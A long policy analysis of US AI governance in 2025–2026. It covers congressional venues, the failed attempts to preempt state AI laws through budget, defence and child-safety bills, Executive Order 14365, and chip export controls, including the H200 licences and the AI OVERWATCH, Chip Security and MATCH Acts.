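The proposed House panel on AI would be a select committee, which the House sets up by resolution for a particular subject. The resolution sets the committee's powers. If the panel could only hold hearings and write reports, bills like the FRONTIER Act would still go to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, whose leaders would lose some publicity but keep their power over the text. If it could also send bills to the House floor, those committees would lose much of their say over AI.

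Incoming committee leaders therefore have good reason to resist the idea, and Semafor reported in November that some were doing so. They could also reasonably argue that their committees have experienced staff and know the industries that use AI. A select committee would give members time to specialise in AI, but developers would know which few legislators to lobby.

In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, wanted a joint committee on AI with members from both chambers. On December 1 he lost the election for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position on the idea.

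House members have already formed a less powerful group. In November more than two dozen joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and the Republican Nathaniel Moran. They plan to help write AI bills. When an AI system fails or someone compromises it, they also plan to ask contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies what happened and inform Congress. A caucus cannot approve bills or compel testimony, so it is not strictly a venue, and no committee chair has to give up anything for it to exist.

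### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

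The accord is an AI-specific arrangement that needed no vote in Congress. Its promises resemble some of the duties in the FRONTIER Act, but it has no licensed verifiers, fines or power to stop a model, and it does not preempt any laws. California law could give some of the promises legal effect, because SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If one of those developers wrote the accord's controls into its framework and then ignored them, the state's attorney general could seek a penalty.

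## Overriding state AI laws through budget, defence and child-safety bills

The White House Accord left state AI laws in force. By then, Trump and Republican leaders in Congress had spent more than a year trying to override them through a budget bill, a defence bill and a package of children's online safety bills. The proposal stayed much the same from bill to bill, so these attempts are the closest thing to a test of how much the venue matters. By early December 2026, Congress had not enacted any version.

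### How a budget bill avoids the 60-vote requirement

Budget reconciliation starts with a resolution in which the House and Senate set targets for spending and revenue and instruct their committees to write provisions that meet them. The budget committees combine these provisions into one bill. Senate debate on the bill is limited to twenty hours, so it can pass without the 60 votes usually needed to end debate.

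The Byrd rule, part of the Congressional Budget Act, limits what senators can pass through this shortcut. Any senator can object to a provision that does not change spending or revenue, or whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to another purpose. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises whether the objection is valid, and setting aside a valid objection takes 60 votes. During the 2025 debate, an amendment by John Cornyn that would have cut Medicaid payments to certain states fell because only 56 senators voted to set aside an objection to it, according to the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2025).

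When debate time runs out, senators can keep offering amendments and vote on them in quick succession, a process called a vote-a-rama. The 2025 vote-a-rama lasted 27 hours, according to Inside Privacy. Riders are vulnerable at this stage because any senator can propose removing one and get a separate vote.

### The ban passes the House

On May 11, 2025, Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, released a section of the budget bill that gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernise federal computer systems with commercial AI. Its third subsection barred states and local governments from enforcing any law "regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. An amendment to remove the ban failed in committee, according to Tech Policy Press' *US House Committee Advances 10 Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation*.

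IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate* describes two changes Republicans made to the text before the full House voted. The ban would cover only AI that had "entered into interstate commerce", and it would exempt state laws that impose criminal penalties. The first change probably made little difference to frontier developers, who sell their models nationwide.

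The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214, without a separate floor vote on the ban. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the bill, said in June that she had not known the ban was in it and would otherwise have voted no. A no vote from her would have defeated the bill.

### The Senate's condition on broadband money

The House's flat ban had no obvious effect on spending, so it would probably have broken the Byrd rule. Ted Cruz, chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, tied the ban to the $42.45 billion Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which funds the extension of internet access. Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025) explains that the budget bill would add $500 million to the program, and states that wanted the money would have to stop enforcing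 their AI laws.

Cruz's drafters also gave parts of the section their own small budgetary effects. One was $25 million for AI infrastructure contracts, which helped the provision pass the parliamentarian's review, according to sources who spoke to Axios (2025). The drafters now called the ban a "temporary pause".

The parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, cleared the provision on June 21 but then reopened her review because a state might be risking its share of the whole fund, not only of the new $500 million. In a June 26 memo, Arnold and Bullock (2025), of the Institute for Law & AI, concluded that a court would most likely read the text as covering all $42.45 billion. The next day MacDonough approved the provision again, on condition that it apply only to the new money, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025).

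Split equally among fifty states, $500 million is $10 million each, while $42.45 billion is $849 million each. California could give up $10 million to keep its AI laws much more easily than $849 million. The ban had become a funding condition so that it could stay in a bill that needed only a simple majority, and rich states could turn the money down.

Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025) reported that senators still disagreed on June 30 about how much money was at stake. Maria Cantwell maintained that the latest wording could put the whole fund at risk, and Cruz denied it. A state attorney general could not have determined the amount from the bill. Democratic committee staff pointed out to Axios that Arielle Roth, a former Cruz aide, was the nominee to run the agency that would apply the condition.

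### The night of the 99–1 vote

Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican, had meanwhile negotiated a compromise that would have shortened the pause to five years and exempted some state laws protecting children and performers. Cruz offered it during the vote-a-rama as amendment 2602, in both their names. Blackburn then backed out, Cruz withdrew the amendment, and the Senate took up her amendment 2814, which removed the whole section.

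Cruz said the compromise could have "passed easily" with Blackburn's support and that Trump had called it "a terrific agreement". He blamed "outside interests". Blackburn said there were "problems with the language", according to WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*.

Secondary accounts give different dates for the Senate vote. News From The States puts it on Monday night, June 30. The Congressional Record lists it as Vote No. 363 in the issue dated June 30, which covers two calendar days because the Senate sat through the night. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025) gives July 1, and the Daily Caller News Foundation reported that senators voted shortly after 4 a.m. that Tuesday. Lennett dates the House's approval of the ban to July, but the bill that the House passed on July 3 was the Senate's version,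 which no longer contained the ban.

Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep the section, so Cruz voted to remove his own provision. The ban had more support in the Senate than the 99-1 vote showed. Microsoft, Meta and the White House's technology advisers had backed it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). But once the compromise collapsed, its supporters had little to gain from an unpopular vote they were going to lose.

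Removing the section required far fewer than 99 votes. If all 47 senators in the Democratic caucus voted to remove it, four Republicans were enough. Blackburn was one, and Lisa Murkowski of Alaska had signed on to her amendment. Some conservatives were also uneasy about voting for the main bill with the ban in it. That bill passed by a single vote, so Republican leaders had good reason to drop the ban.

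### The defence bill for 2026

Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than six decades. The House and Senate Armed Services committees each write a version, usually over the spring and summer. MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* reported that the House committee worked through about 70 amendments to the 2027 bill in a 14-hour session. Each chamber is then supposed to pass its version before the two negotiate a compromise.

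The two committees' chairs and senior minority-party members lead the negotiations, mostly in private. Each chamber's leaders join them on subjects outside defence. The negotiators can drop provisions that one chamber passed and add ones that neither passed. Both chambers then vote on the final text, normally without a chance to amend it, so nobody can force a vote like Blackburn's.

In November 2025, Steve Scalise tried to add a ban on state AI laws to the NDAA at this stage, after both chambers had passed versions without one. Negotiators hoped to finish within days. On November 18, Trump urged Congress to "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill". Quinlan reported the next day that the sponsors had not released details of the language, so outsiders could not tell how long the ban would last or which laws it would cover.

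The final bill did not include the ban. Scalise said publicly that the defence bill was not the best place for it, but he did not say who objected, and the negotiators held no vote showing who did. The most likely obstacle was the Senate's 60-vote requirement, which applies to the defence bill but had not applied to the budget bill. Republicans held 53 seats, so they needed at least seven votes from the Democratic caucus. Brian Schatz, a Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, had already called the language a "poison pill".

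Republican reluctance may also have played a part. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology noted in November that neither John Thune, the Senate majority leader, nor Mike Johnson, the House speaker, had done much to promote the ban. He also argued that it had nothing to do with defence. Many riders that do get into the bill are also unrelated to defence, so this can hardly explain the result by itself, though it gave negotiators an easy reason to refuse.

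### The child-safety bargain

The budget and defence bills contained no technology-related concessions to opponents of the ban. In 2026 the ban's supporters instead tried attaching preemption to laws that some of those opponents wanted.

Blackburn was the obvious person to approach because she had argued in 2025 that Congress should not stop states from protecting people until it had passed laws such as her Kids Online Safety Act. That bill would require online platforms to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors. The Senate passed it in July 2024 as part of a package, but House Republican leaders opposed it and it did not become law.

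In March 2026 she proposed the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which combined preemption of state AI laws with the Kids Online Safety Act. The draft would also require chatbot developers to prevent foreseeable harm, require age checks for chatbots and ban "AI companions" for minors. It would give performers a federal right over digital copies of their voice and likeness. For conservatives, it included audits of high-risk AI systems for political bias. To reassure people worried about losing state safety laws, it would have the Energy Department test advanced systems for severe risks.

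Each addition might win votes, but several also created new opponents. The draft would repeal Section 230, the law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Large technology companies wanted preemption, but those that run social networks would have lost one of their most valuable legal protections in exchange. Senators from both parties had questioned repeal at a hearing two days before Lennett's article appeared.

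The House Energy and Commerce Committee had advanced its own package of child-safety bills, largely on party lines. The committee removed the duty of care that was central to the Senate's bill and broadened a clause overriding state laws on children's online safety, which was separate from the proposed block on state AI laws. Senators were supposed to accept the loss of state AI laws in return for strong federal protection of children. The House package made that bargain less attractive because it offered weaker protection and would also override some state child-safety laws.

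Blackburn and Senate Democrats objected to the House's changes. The White House's June talks with senators over a three-year block had not produced a law by early December. A bill of this kind needs 60 votes in the Senate, and its supporters had to settle both a dispute about AI and an older one about social media.

### What the president can do alone

The White House had prepared an executive order before the defence bill failed, and FedScoop reporters had seen a draft by November 19, when Scalise was still looking for support. Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. It set up the task force to sue states, restricted some broadband funding, and required the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws. California had the most to lose, since it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the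 crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

An executive order only directs federal agencies, so it cannot override a state law. In this order, the president also asked Congress for a national standard that would forbid conflicting state laws.

The Justice Department's task force can sue a state, but it has to persuade a judge that the state law conflicts with existing federal law or violates the Constitution, for example by discriminating against businesses from other states. A victory would remove only the law or clause in question. The department would need separate cases against California, New York and Illinois, and each state could pass a revised law if it lost.

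A lawsuit can still influence legislators before a judge decides anything, as the one against Colorado's AI Act may have done.

The funding restriction covers BEAD's non-deployment funds, the money left over after a state has paid for its broadband networks. Cruz had tried to use the same fund. Without an act of Congress, the Commerce Department can add only conditions that the broadband statute allows. A state that lost money could argue that the statute does not allow this one, and might add that the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a similar condition. The vote would carry less weight than the statutory argument, because courts are wary of reading much into what Congress declined to pass.

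On March 20, 2026, the White House published a legislative framework listing what it wanted from Congress. It proposed overriding state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" but keeping general laws that protect children and consumers, local zoning rules for data centres, and rules for a state's own use of AI. The framework has no legal force, but it was useful in bargaining because Republicans in Congress could tell from it roughly what the president would sign.

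The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2 to 0 on July 1, 2026, to seek comment on its proposed statement on preemption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The FTC enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. Trump's order had asked it to explain when that ban overrides state laws that require developers to change truthful outputs.

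A company sued by a state could cite the FTC's statement, but the judge would not have to agree with it, because federal courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes in 2024. Even if judges accepted the FTC's theory, it would probably not apply to the main duties in the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, because publishing a safety framework and reporting incidents do not require a developer to alter truthful output.

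By the end of November 2026, neither the task force nor the FTC's theory had led to a court ruling on whether federal law displaces a state AI law. Utah's frontier bill died after the White House attacked it, but Illinois enacted SB 315. Connecticut's governor signed SB 5, a broad AI law, after CCIA had asked him to veto it, according to Broadband Breakfast. Executive pressure seems to have worked best in Utah, whose leaders were from the president's party.

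### Four explanations for the failures

| Attempt | Text | Gatekeeper | Decisive step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget bill in the House, May 2025 | Ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws | Energy and Commerce Committee | A single floor vote on the whole bill | Passed, 215–214 |
| Budget bill in the Senate, June–July 2025 | Ten-year pause as a condition on broadband money | Parliamentarian, then a simple majority | Blackburn leaves the compromise and forces a separate vote | Removed, 99–1 |
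| Defence bill, November–December 2025 | Never published | Armed Services negotiators and chamber leaders | Leaders drop it in private talks | Left out without a recorded vote |
| Child-safety package, 2026 | Three-year block in exchange for online safety laws (June version) | Committee chairs, then 60 senators | The chambers disagree on protections for children | Not enacted by early December 2026 |
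| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Lawsuits and limits on broadband money | The president, then the courts | Trump's signature | In force, but cannot displace a state law |

It is impossible to isolate the effect of the venue on these attempts, because the text, the timing, the public's familiarity with the issue and what supporters offered in return also changed each time. Each defeat also affected the next attempt, since opponents had organised by the time Scalise turned to the defence bill. Still, some explanations fit the record better than others.

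Procedure only partly explains why the attempts failed. The 60-vote requirement helps explain the failure of the defence and child-safety attempts, but it did not apply to the budget bill. The parliamentarian twice approved the ban under the Byrd rule, so it needed only a simple majority, which it could not keep.

Republicans controlled both chambers, so procedure explains better than party control why the House and Senate treated the same budget bill differently. House members had to accept or reject the entire bill, which protected the ban, while Senate rules allowed Blackburn to single it out. The defence bill offered similar protection, but only to riders that the negotiators were willing to include.

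The ban's breadth was a common complaint, and its sponsors kept narrowing it. But breadth may not have been the main problem, because the Senate's version, which states could avoid by giving up some money, did worse than the House's outright ban. The five-year compromise would have been a better test, and Cruz may be right that it had enough support to pass, but he withdrew it before a vote. The defence bill can't be used as a test because nobody published its text.

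Much of the other evidence that the lack of a federal standard mattered comes from Blackburn. On the Senate floor in 2025 she complained that Congress had failed to legislate on online privacy and deepfakes. "But you know who has passed it? It is our states," she said, according to Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*. Nine months later, when preemption came with the federal protections she wanted, she wrote it into her own bill. But the 203 state lawmakers who wrote to Congress in June 2026 opposed a three-year block even in a draft that included federal safety rules. Some may have thought the federal rules too weak, and others may object to losing state power whatever they get in return.

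The breadth of the opposition explains more of the failures than any other factor. It included Republicans with influence over Republican senators, such as Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, who led a group of governors against the 2025 ban. In March 2026 more than 50 Republican state legislators wrote to Trump that they were "deeply concerned" about his administration's interference with state AI bills. Every attempt met this opposition, which needed to win over only a few Republican senators to defeat the budget version.

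The House vote also fits this explanation, because opponents had only eleven days between the release of the text and the vote. At least one member who voted for the bill had missed the ban. The Senate voted forty days later, which gave governors, attorneys general and parents' groups time to reach senators. Schattschneider saw this advantage in slow procedures. The same reasoning may explain why Scalise wanted to add the ban to the defence bill in its last days, but by then opponents were watching for it.

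From January 2027, supporters of preemption will have fewer venues. Reconciliation requires a budget resolution, which Democrats will control in both chambers, and the 44 Republican senators will need 16 Democrats to reach 60 votes on an ordinary bill. Keith reported that at the December 1 panel, neither Doug Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, nor Alan Butler of EPIC expected a comprehensive federal AI law within a year. Matt Schruers of CCIA expected Congress to do something but doubted it would be comprehensive.

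## Chip export controls in the Commerce Department and the defence bill

Congressional leaders kept the ban on state AI laws out of the defence bill in 2025, but a year later they agreed to put three bills on semiconductor exports into the next one. These bills would limit decisions that the Commerce Department has so far made largely alone, including which Chinese companies may buy advanced AI chips.

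These decisions affect who can build a frontier model, because training one takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Nvidia's H200, a chip for AI data centres, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a developer might get 40 percent of that speed in practice. At that rate, 10,000 H200s would need about 290 days to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, and 100,000 would need about 29 days. Developers also need chips to run a finished model, so a shortage limits how many customers they can serve.

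### How the department makes a chip rule

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department power over exports of sensitive goods, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules. BIS defines the chips it wants to control mainly by their total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H200 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000.

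BIS then lists the countries for which exporters need a licence and says how it will judge applications. Under a "presumption of denial", it expects to refuse an application. Under case-by-case review, officials can approve a sale if they think the conditions are strict enough. The departments of State, Defense and Energy also review applications.

Chipmakers can respond to a limit by designing a chip that falls just below it. In October 2023, a year after the first broad controls on AI chips for China, BIS dropped the speed of connections between chips as a test and adopted performance density, a chip's processing power relative to its size. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* notes that the new rules also covered less capable chips and more countries.

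The bureau can also restrict sales to particular buyers by putting them on its Entity List, which means exporters need a licence to supply them. On November 23, 2026, it added Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and large Nvidia customer, along with six other Southeast Asian companies. The bureau can also write to a single exporter to require a licence for a particular shipment.

Few people control these decisions. The 2018 Act lets BIS skip the usual public comment, which it often does by issuing an interim rule, and courts can review export rules only on narrow grounds. Licence applications are normally confidential, so rival companies and most legislators do not know what BIS has approved. The president can overrule everyone involved, which makes access to him very valuable.

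### The diffusion rule and the H200

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule on January 15, 2025, five days before it left office. The rule would have extended chip licensing to most of the world and sorted countries into tiers with different allowances. It was meant to control where large data centres were built as well as which chips reached China. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not introduce a replacement for eighteen months.

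Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but they could apparently get around the controls by renting time on the same chips in another country. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, partly to meet this demand.

In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, Trump agreed to let the company sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. A BIS rule in January 2026 replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X. It also set conditions, including outside review of the chips, limits tied to US sales and a 25 percent share of the revenue for the US government. The rule loosened the controls, though the Commerce Department stresses the added security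 conditions. Before it, exporters could expect a refusal whatever conditions they accepted.

According to a House committee's summary of testimony by Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, the Commerce Department sent the proposed conditions to Nvidia in advance, and the company asked Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps other Chinese customers for edits. Teter then presented the customers' views to US agencies on a call. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* adds that it is unclear whether the department adopted any of the changes. Regulators often ask companies whether a condition is workable, but here prospective buyers could comment on security conditions meant to restrain them, while the public could not.

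### What the licensing records contain

On November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the 2018 Act to publish licensing records. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and the Commerce Department had approved more than 879,000, about a quarter. If all the approved chips were H200s and a single developer could use them together, they could perform 10^26 operations in just over three days.

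The committee emphasised approvals for companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Tencent had permission to buy 150,000 chips, Alibaba 75,000, Baidu 43,000 and BYD 4,000, together 31 percent of the total. But only Tencent, with 17 percent, was on the list when the department approved the sales. The Pentagon had added the other three in February, withdrawn that list, and added them again in June, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. The records also show that officials sometimes refused requests, since Alibaba had asked for about 950,000 chips and was allowed 75,000.

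None of the approved chips had reached China by May, and in July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the three months to October, then said it had stopped shipping them. The licence conditions did not keep every chip from military-linked buyers. Reuters reported in November that a Chinese university with close ties to the army had bought H200s the month before, even though it was on a US export blacklist.

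### Renting chips in other countries

BIS released its interim rule on remote access on November 16, 2026. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power (about 750 H200s) to a company based in China, Macau or another restricted country. At 40 percent of full speed, 750 H200s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so the limit is far below what a frontier developer would rent. A customer cannot avoid the limit by splitting its work among several sites, because BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that share workloads.

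The rule applies to data-centre operators as well as exporters, even if their chips arrived years ago. Operators that already provide significant computing power to restricted companies have 90 days to get a licence. If an operator will not say who its customers are, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt, so a Chinese video app could rent chips to rank its videos but not to generate new ones.

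Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of smuggling. Recipients with US headquarters are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. The same document formally repealed the diffusion rule, although the new limit on small orders exempt from licensing is stricter. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the diffusion rule would have let companies export more than twice as much computing power in such orders.

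WilmerHale also questions whether BIS has the authority for all of this. The bureau used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. It asked Congress to pass a Remote Access Security Act to cover such services, but Congress did not. BIS now says that its 2023 rules already required a licence for some rentals, such as when a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It has told companies that broke those rules to report themselves.

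BIS said in its announcement that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's security staff. WilmerHale reads this as a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing it. If so, companies that want looser controls can lose inside the executive branch too, when officials outside BIS have the president's support.

### The GAIN AI Act

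Congress had tried to limit the department's choices before the H200 decision. In 2025 Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before Chinese ones. A chipmaker seeking an export licence would have had to certify that it had given US customers priority, according to Mondaq.

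The Senate included the GAIN AI Act in its version of the fiscal year 2026 defence bill, which it passed 77 to 20 on October 9, 2025. Because senators were voting on the whole bill, the result is weak evidence of support for the Act itself. In the House, Republican John Moolenaar and Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi offered a similar amendment, but it never got a floor vote (Baker Botts, *America First for AI Chips*), so the House version had no such provision.

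Negotiators dropped the Senate's provision after lobbying by Nvidia and opposition from the White House. Banks later told Huang at a hearing that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat the bill. The negotiators were willing to accept other restrictions on technology for China. The final bill, which Trump signed on December 18, wrote limits on American investment in Chinese AI and semiconductor companies into law, according to Mayer Brown's *2026 NDAA Updates To Outbound Investment Rule* (2026).

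Banks says the January 2026 rule on H200s adopted the core principles of the GAIN AI Act, because it tied exports to supply for American customers. But the Commerce Department can still undo that rule on its own.

### Four proposals for the 2027 bill

The proposals for fiscal year 2027 cover different stages between making a chip and using it, but the BLADE Act does not concern chips.

| Proposal | What it restricts | Main method | Status on December 4, 2026 |
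|---|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Sales of advanced chips to China and other "countries of concern", and remote use of them | A ban on the most powerful chips; advance notice to Congress for others | Leaders agreed to include it |
| Chip Security Act | Smuggling of chips after export | Location tracking or inventory monitoring | Leaders agreed to include it |
| MATCH Act | Sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment | Talks with allies, then US controls on foreign suppliers | Leaders agreed to include it, with a softer rule on servicing |
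| BLADE Act | Copying of US models through their outputs | A public list of attackers, export controls and sanctions | Not among the bills reported as agreed |

Banks and Warren also introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) on April 30. It has two categories of data-centre chips: "covered" chips include those with a TPP of at least 4,800, and "restricted" chips include those with a TPP of at least 21,000. Nvidia's H200, at about 16,000, is only in the first category, while its newer Blackwell chips are in the second. To stop companies from designing new chips just under the higher limit, the bill also restricts any chip first marketed after January 1, 2026, with a TPP of 4,800 or more.

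Before approving a sale of covered chips to China, BIS would have to send the application to two congressional committees and wait at least 30 days. It would also have to certify, among other things, that the buyer would not help China's military and that the sale would not reduce the US lead in total computing power. The April text would also cancel all existing licences, including those in Mast's records, and bar BIS from granting new ones until it had given Congress a national AI strategy.

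Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) compares Mast's House version to the review of foreign arms sales, which lets Congress block a sale by passing a resolution. But the president can veto the resolution, as Trump did three times in 2019, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. The certifications may matter more in practice, because officials would have to put their reasons in writing and defend them if the chips reached the Chinese military.

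The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to locate or account for advanced chips abroad. The Semiconductor Industry Association has called such mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia weakened this objection on November 30, when it told some overseas cloud companies to adopt its chip-tracking software. But customers who agree to install the software are easier to monitor than smugglers, who would want to disable it.

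The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines. Dutch and Japanese companies, such as ASML and Tokyo Electron, make some of the most important ones, so American controls alone leave China other suppliers. The bill would give allies 150 days to show progress on matching US restrictions, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls. After that, the Commerce Department would use the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with American technology. Using the rule could damage relations with allies, and ASML expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

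The BLADE Act targets "distillation", in which a developer trains its model on the answers of another developer's model. Senator Bill Hagerty, a Tennessee Republican, introduced it in August 2026 with senators from both parties. PolicyRisk's *BLADE Act* says the Commerce Department would list foreign companies that distil American models or supply fake accounts for doing so. A Chinese developer could distil a model with few advanced chips, so the other three bills would not stop it.

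### From the Senate's version to an agreed one

The Senate Armed Services Committee reported its defence bill on June 15, 2026. In July the bill's managers put the AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH Acts into a manager's amendment, a package of changes that avoids a separate vote on each. According to a news report reproduced in Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026), this version shortened the ban on the most powerful chips from two years to 18 months. Democrats then blocked debate on the whole bill because of the Iran war and its cost. The vote was 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes required.

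The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved versions of the same three proposals as separate bills. The House passed its own defence bill on July 22. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* gives the vote as 219 to 206, while Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA* gives it as 216 to 212. In November, House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries referred to the chip limits as part of the Senate's version and promised to work to keep them in the final bill.

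By then the White House was helping to edit the proposals without endorsing them. It had added provisions on Chinese use of chips in overseas data centres to the AI OVERWATCH Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). If Congress passes these provisions, they could give the interim rule on remote access a firmer legal basis.

Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, which has jurisdiction over export controls, gave the last approval on December 3. People familiar with the talks told Eastland, for *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that House and Senate leaders had already agreed and that the three bills had changed little. One concession to equipment makers would let companies such as ASML service restricted machines in China with permission, instead of banning the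 work outright. The BLADE Act was not among the agreed bills, although Scott is one of its sponsors.

Leaders had not released the final text by December 4, and both chambers still had to pass it. Eastland says the ban on the most powerful chips would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe a version circulating in November that would make it permanent.

### Whether to sell

Supporters of chip sales to China argue that it will build its own industry if it cannot buy from the United States. They say Nvidia will struggle to win back customers who have written their software for Huawei's chips, and Washington will lose whatever influence comes from those customers' dependence on American technology. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.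 The former member of Congress who wrote it compares the new proposals to a provision he voted for in the 1998 defence bill, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers then began selling satellites without American parts, and the US industry suffered.

The satellite case is a fair warning, but foreign rivals could already build good satellites, while China still cannot make the most advanced chips in large numbers. That is why the MATCH Act's limits on chipmaking equipment matter. A ban on chip sales gives Chinese manufacturers more customers, and limits on equipment make it harder for them to supply those customers.

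Huawei's recent growth is also weak evidence against controls. The US government had approved sales of hundreds of thousands of H200s to China by May 2026, but the Chinese government did not let companies buy them until later in the year. Huawei gained customers while American policy was loosening, though earlier controls may have persuaded the Chinese government to favour domestic chips. Nvidia does not seem to need its Chinese H200 sales to fund research, as the $2.4 billion they brought in was only about 2.2 percent of its data-centre revenue that quarter.

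Advocates of controls say that the US lead in AI depends on having more computing power than China. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, argued this in *Ricketts, Coons Introduce SAFE Chips Act* (2025), a statement on an earlier bill. Advocates also worry about military use, because Chinese law can require companies to help the security services and a civilian data centre can train military models. Even controls that some buyers evade can help preserve the US lead in computing power, because they make a large cluster of chips slower and more expensive to assemble. They do less to prevent military use, because many military applications need far fewer chips than a frontier model does.

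### Access to the president and votes in Congress

Nvidia did well when Trump made the decision. He approved its H200 exports, and the White House helped it defeat the GAIN AI Act. Trump is close to Huang, and in November 2026 he pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang as chief executive after Huang resigned. In Congress, the company has to win over both Republicans who see chip sales as a military risk and Democrats who also distrust the president's dealings with large companies.

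The GAIN AI Act showed that a bipartisan majority is not enough by itself. In 2025 the White House got the provision removed from the defence bill during negotiations, without having to threaten a veto publicly. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the 2027 defence bill because he wants more military spending and money for the Iran war, but the White House does most of its bargaining before the bill reaches the president's desk. Trump did veto the defence bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him.

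By the end of 2026, reports that Megaspeed might have smuggled Nvidia chips to China, which Megaspeed denies, had made it harder for Republicans to defend Nvidia. Critics could also cite figures from Mast's records. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* adds that Republican leaders had a reason to settle the terms before Democrats took over in January.

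The three bills got into the Senate's version in July, months before the election and the new reports about Megaspeed, so none of this explains how they got there. The support already existed, and the autumn's events may have mattered mainly by making it harder for the White House to have the bills removed again. Banks had also made agreement easier by presenting the AI OVERWATCH Act as a way to write Trump's own policy into law. Trump had repeatedly opposed selling Blackwell chips to China, so he could accept a ban on those sales without reversing himself. The bill would still prevent him from changing his mind, as he had done with the H200.

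## Military contracts and limits on military AI

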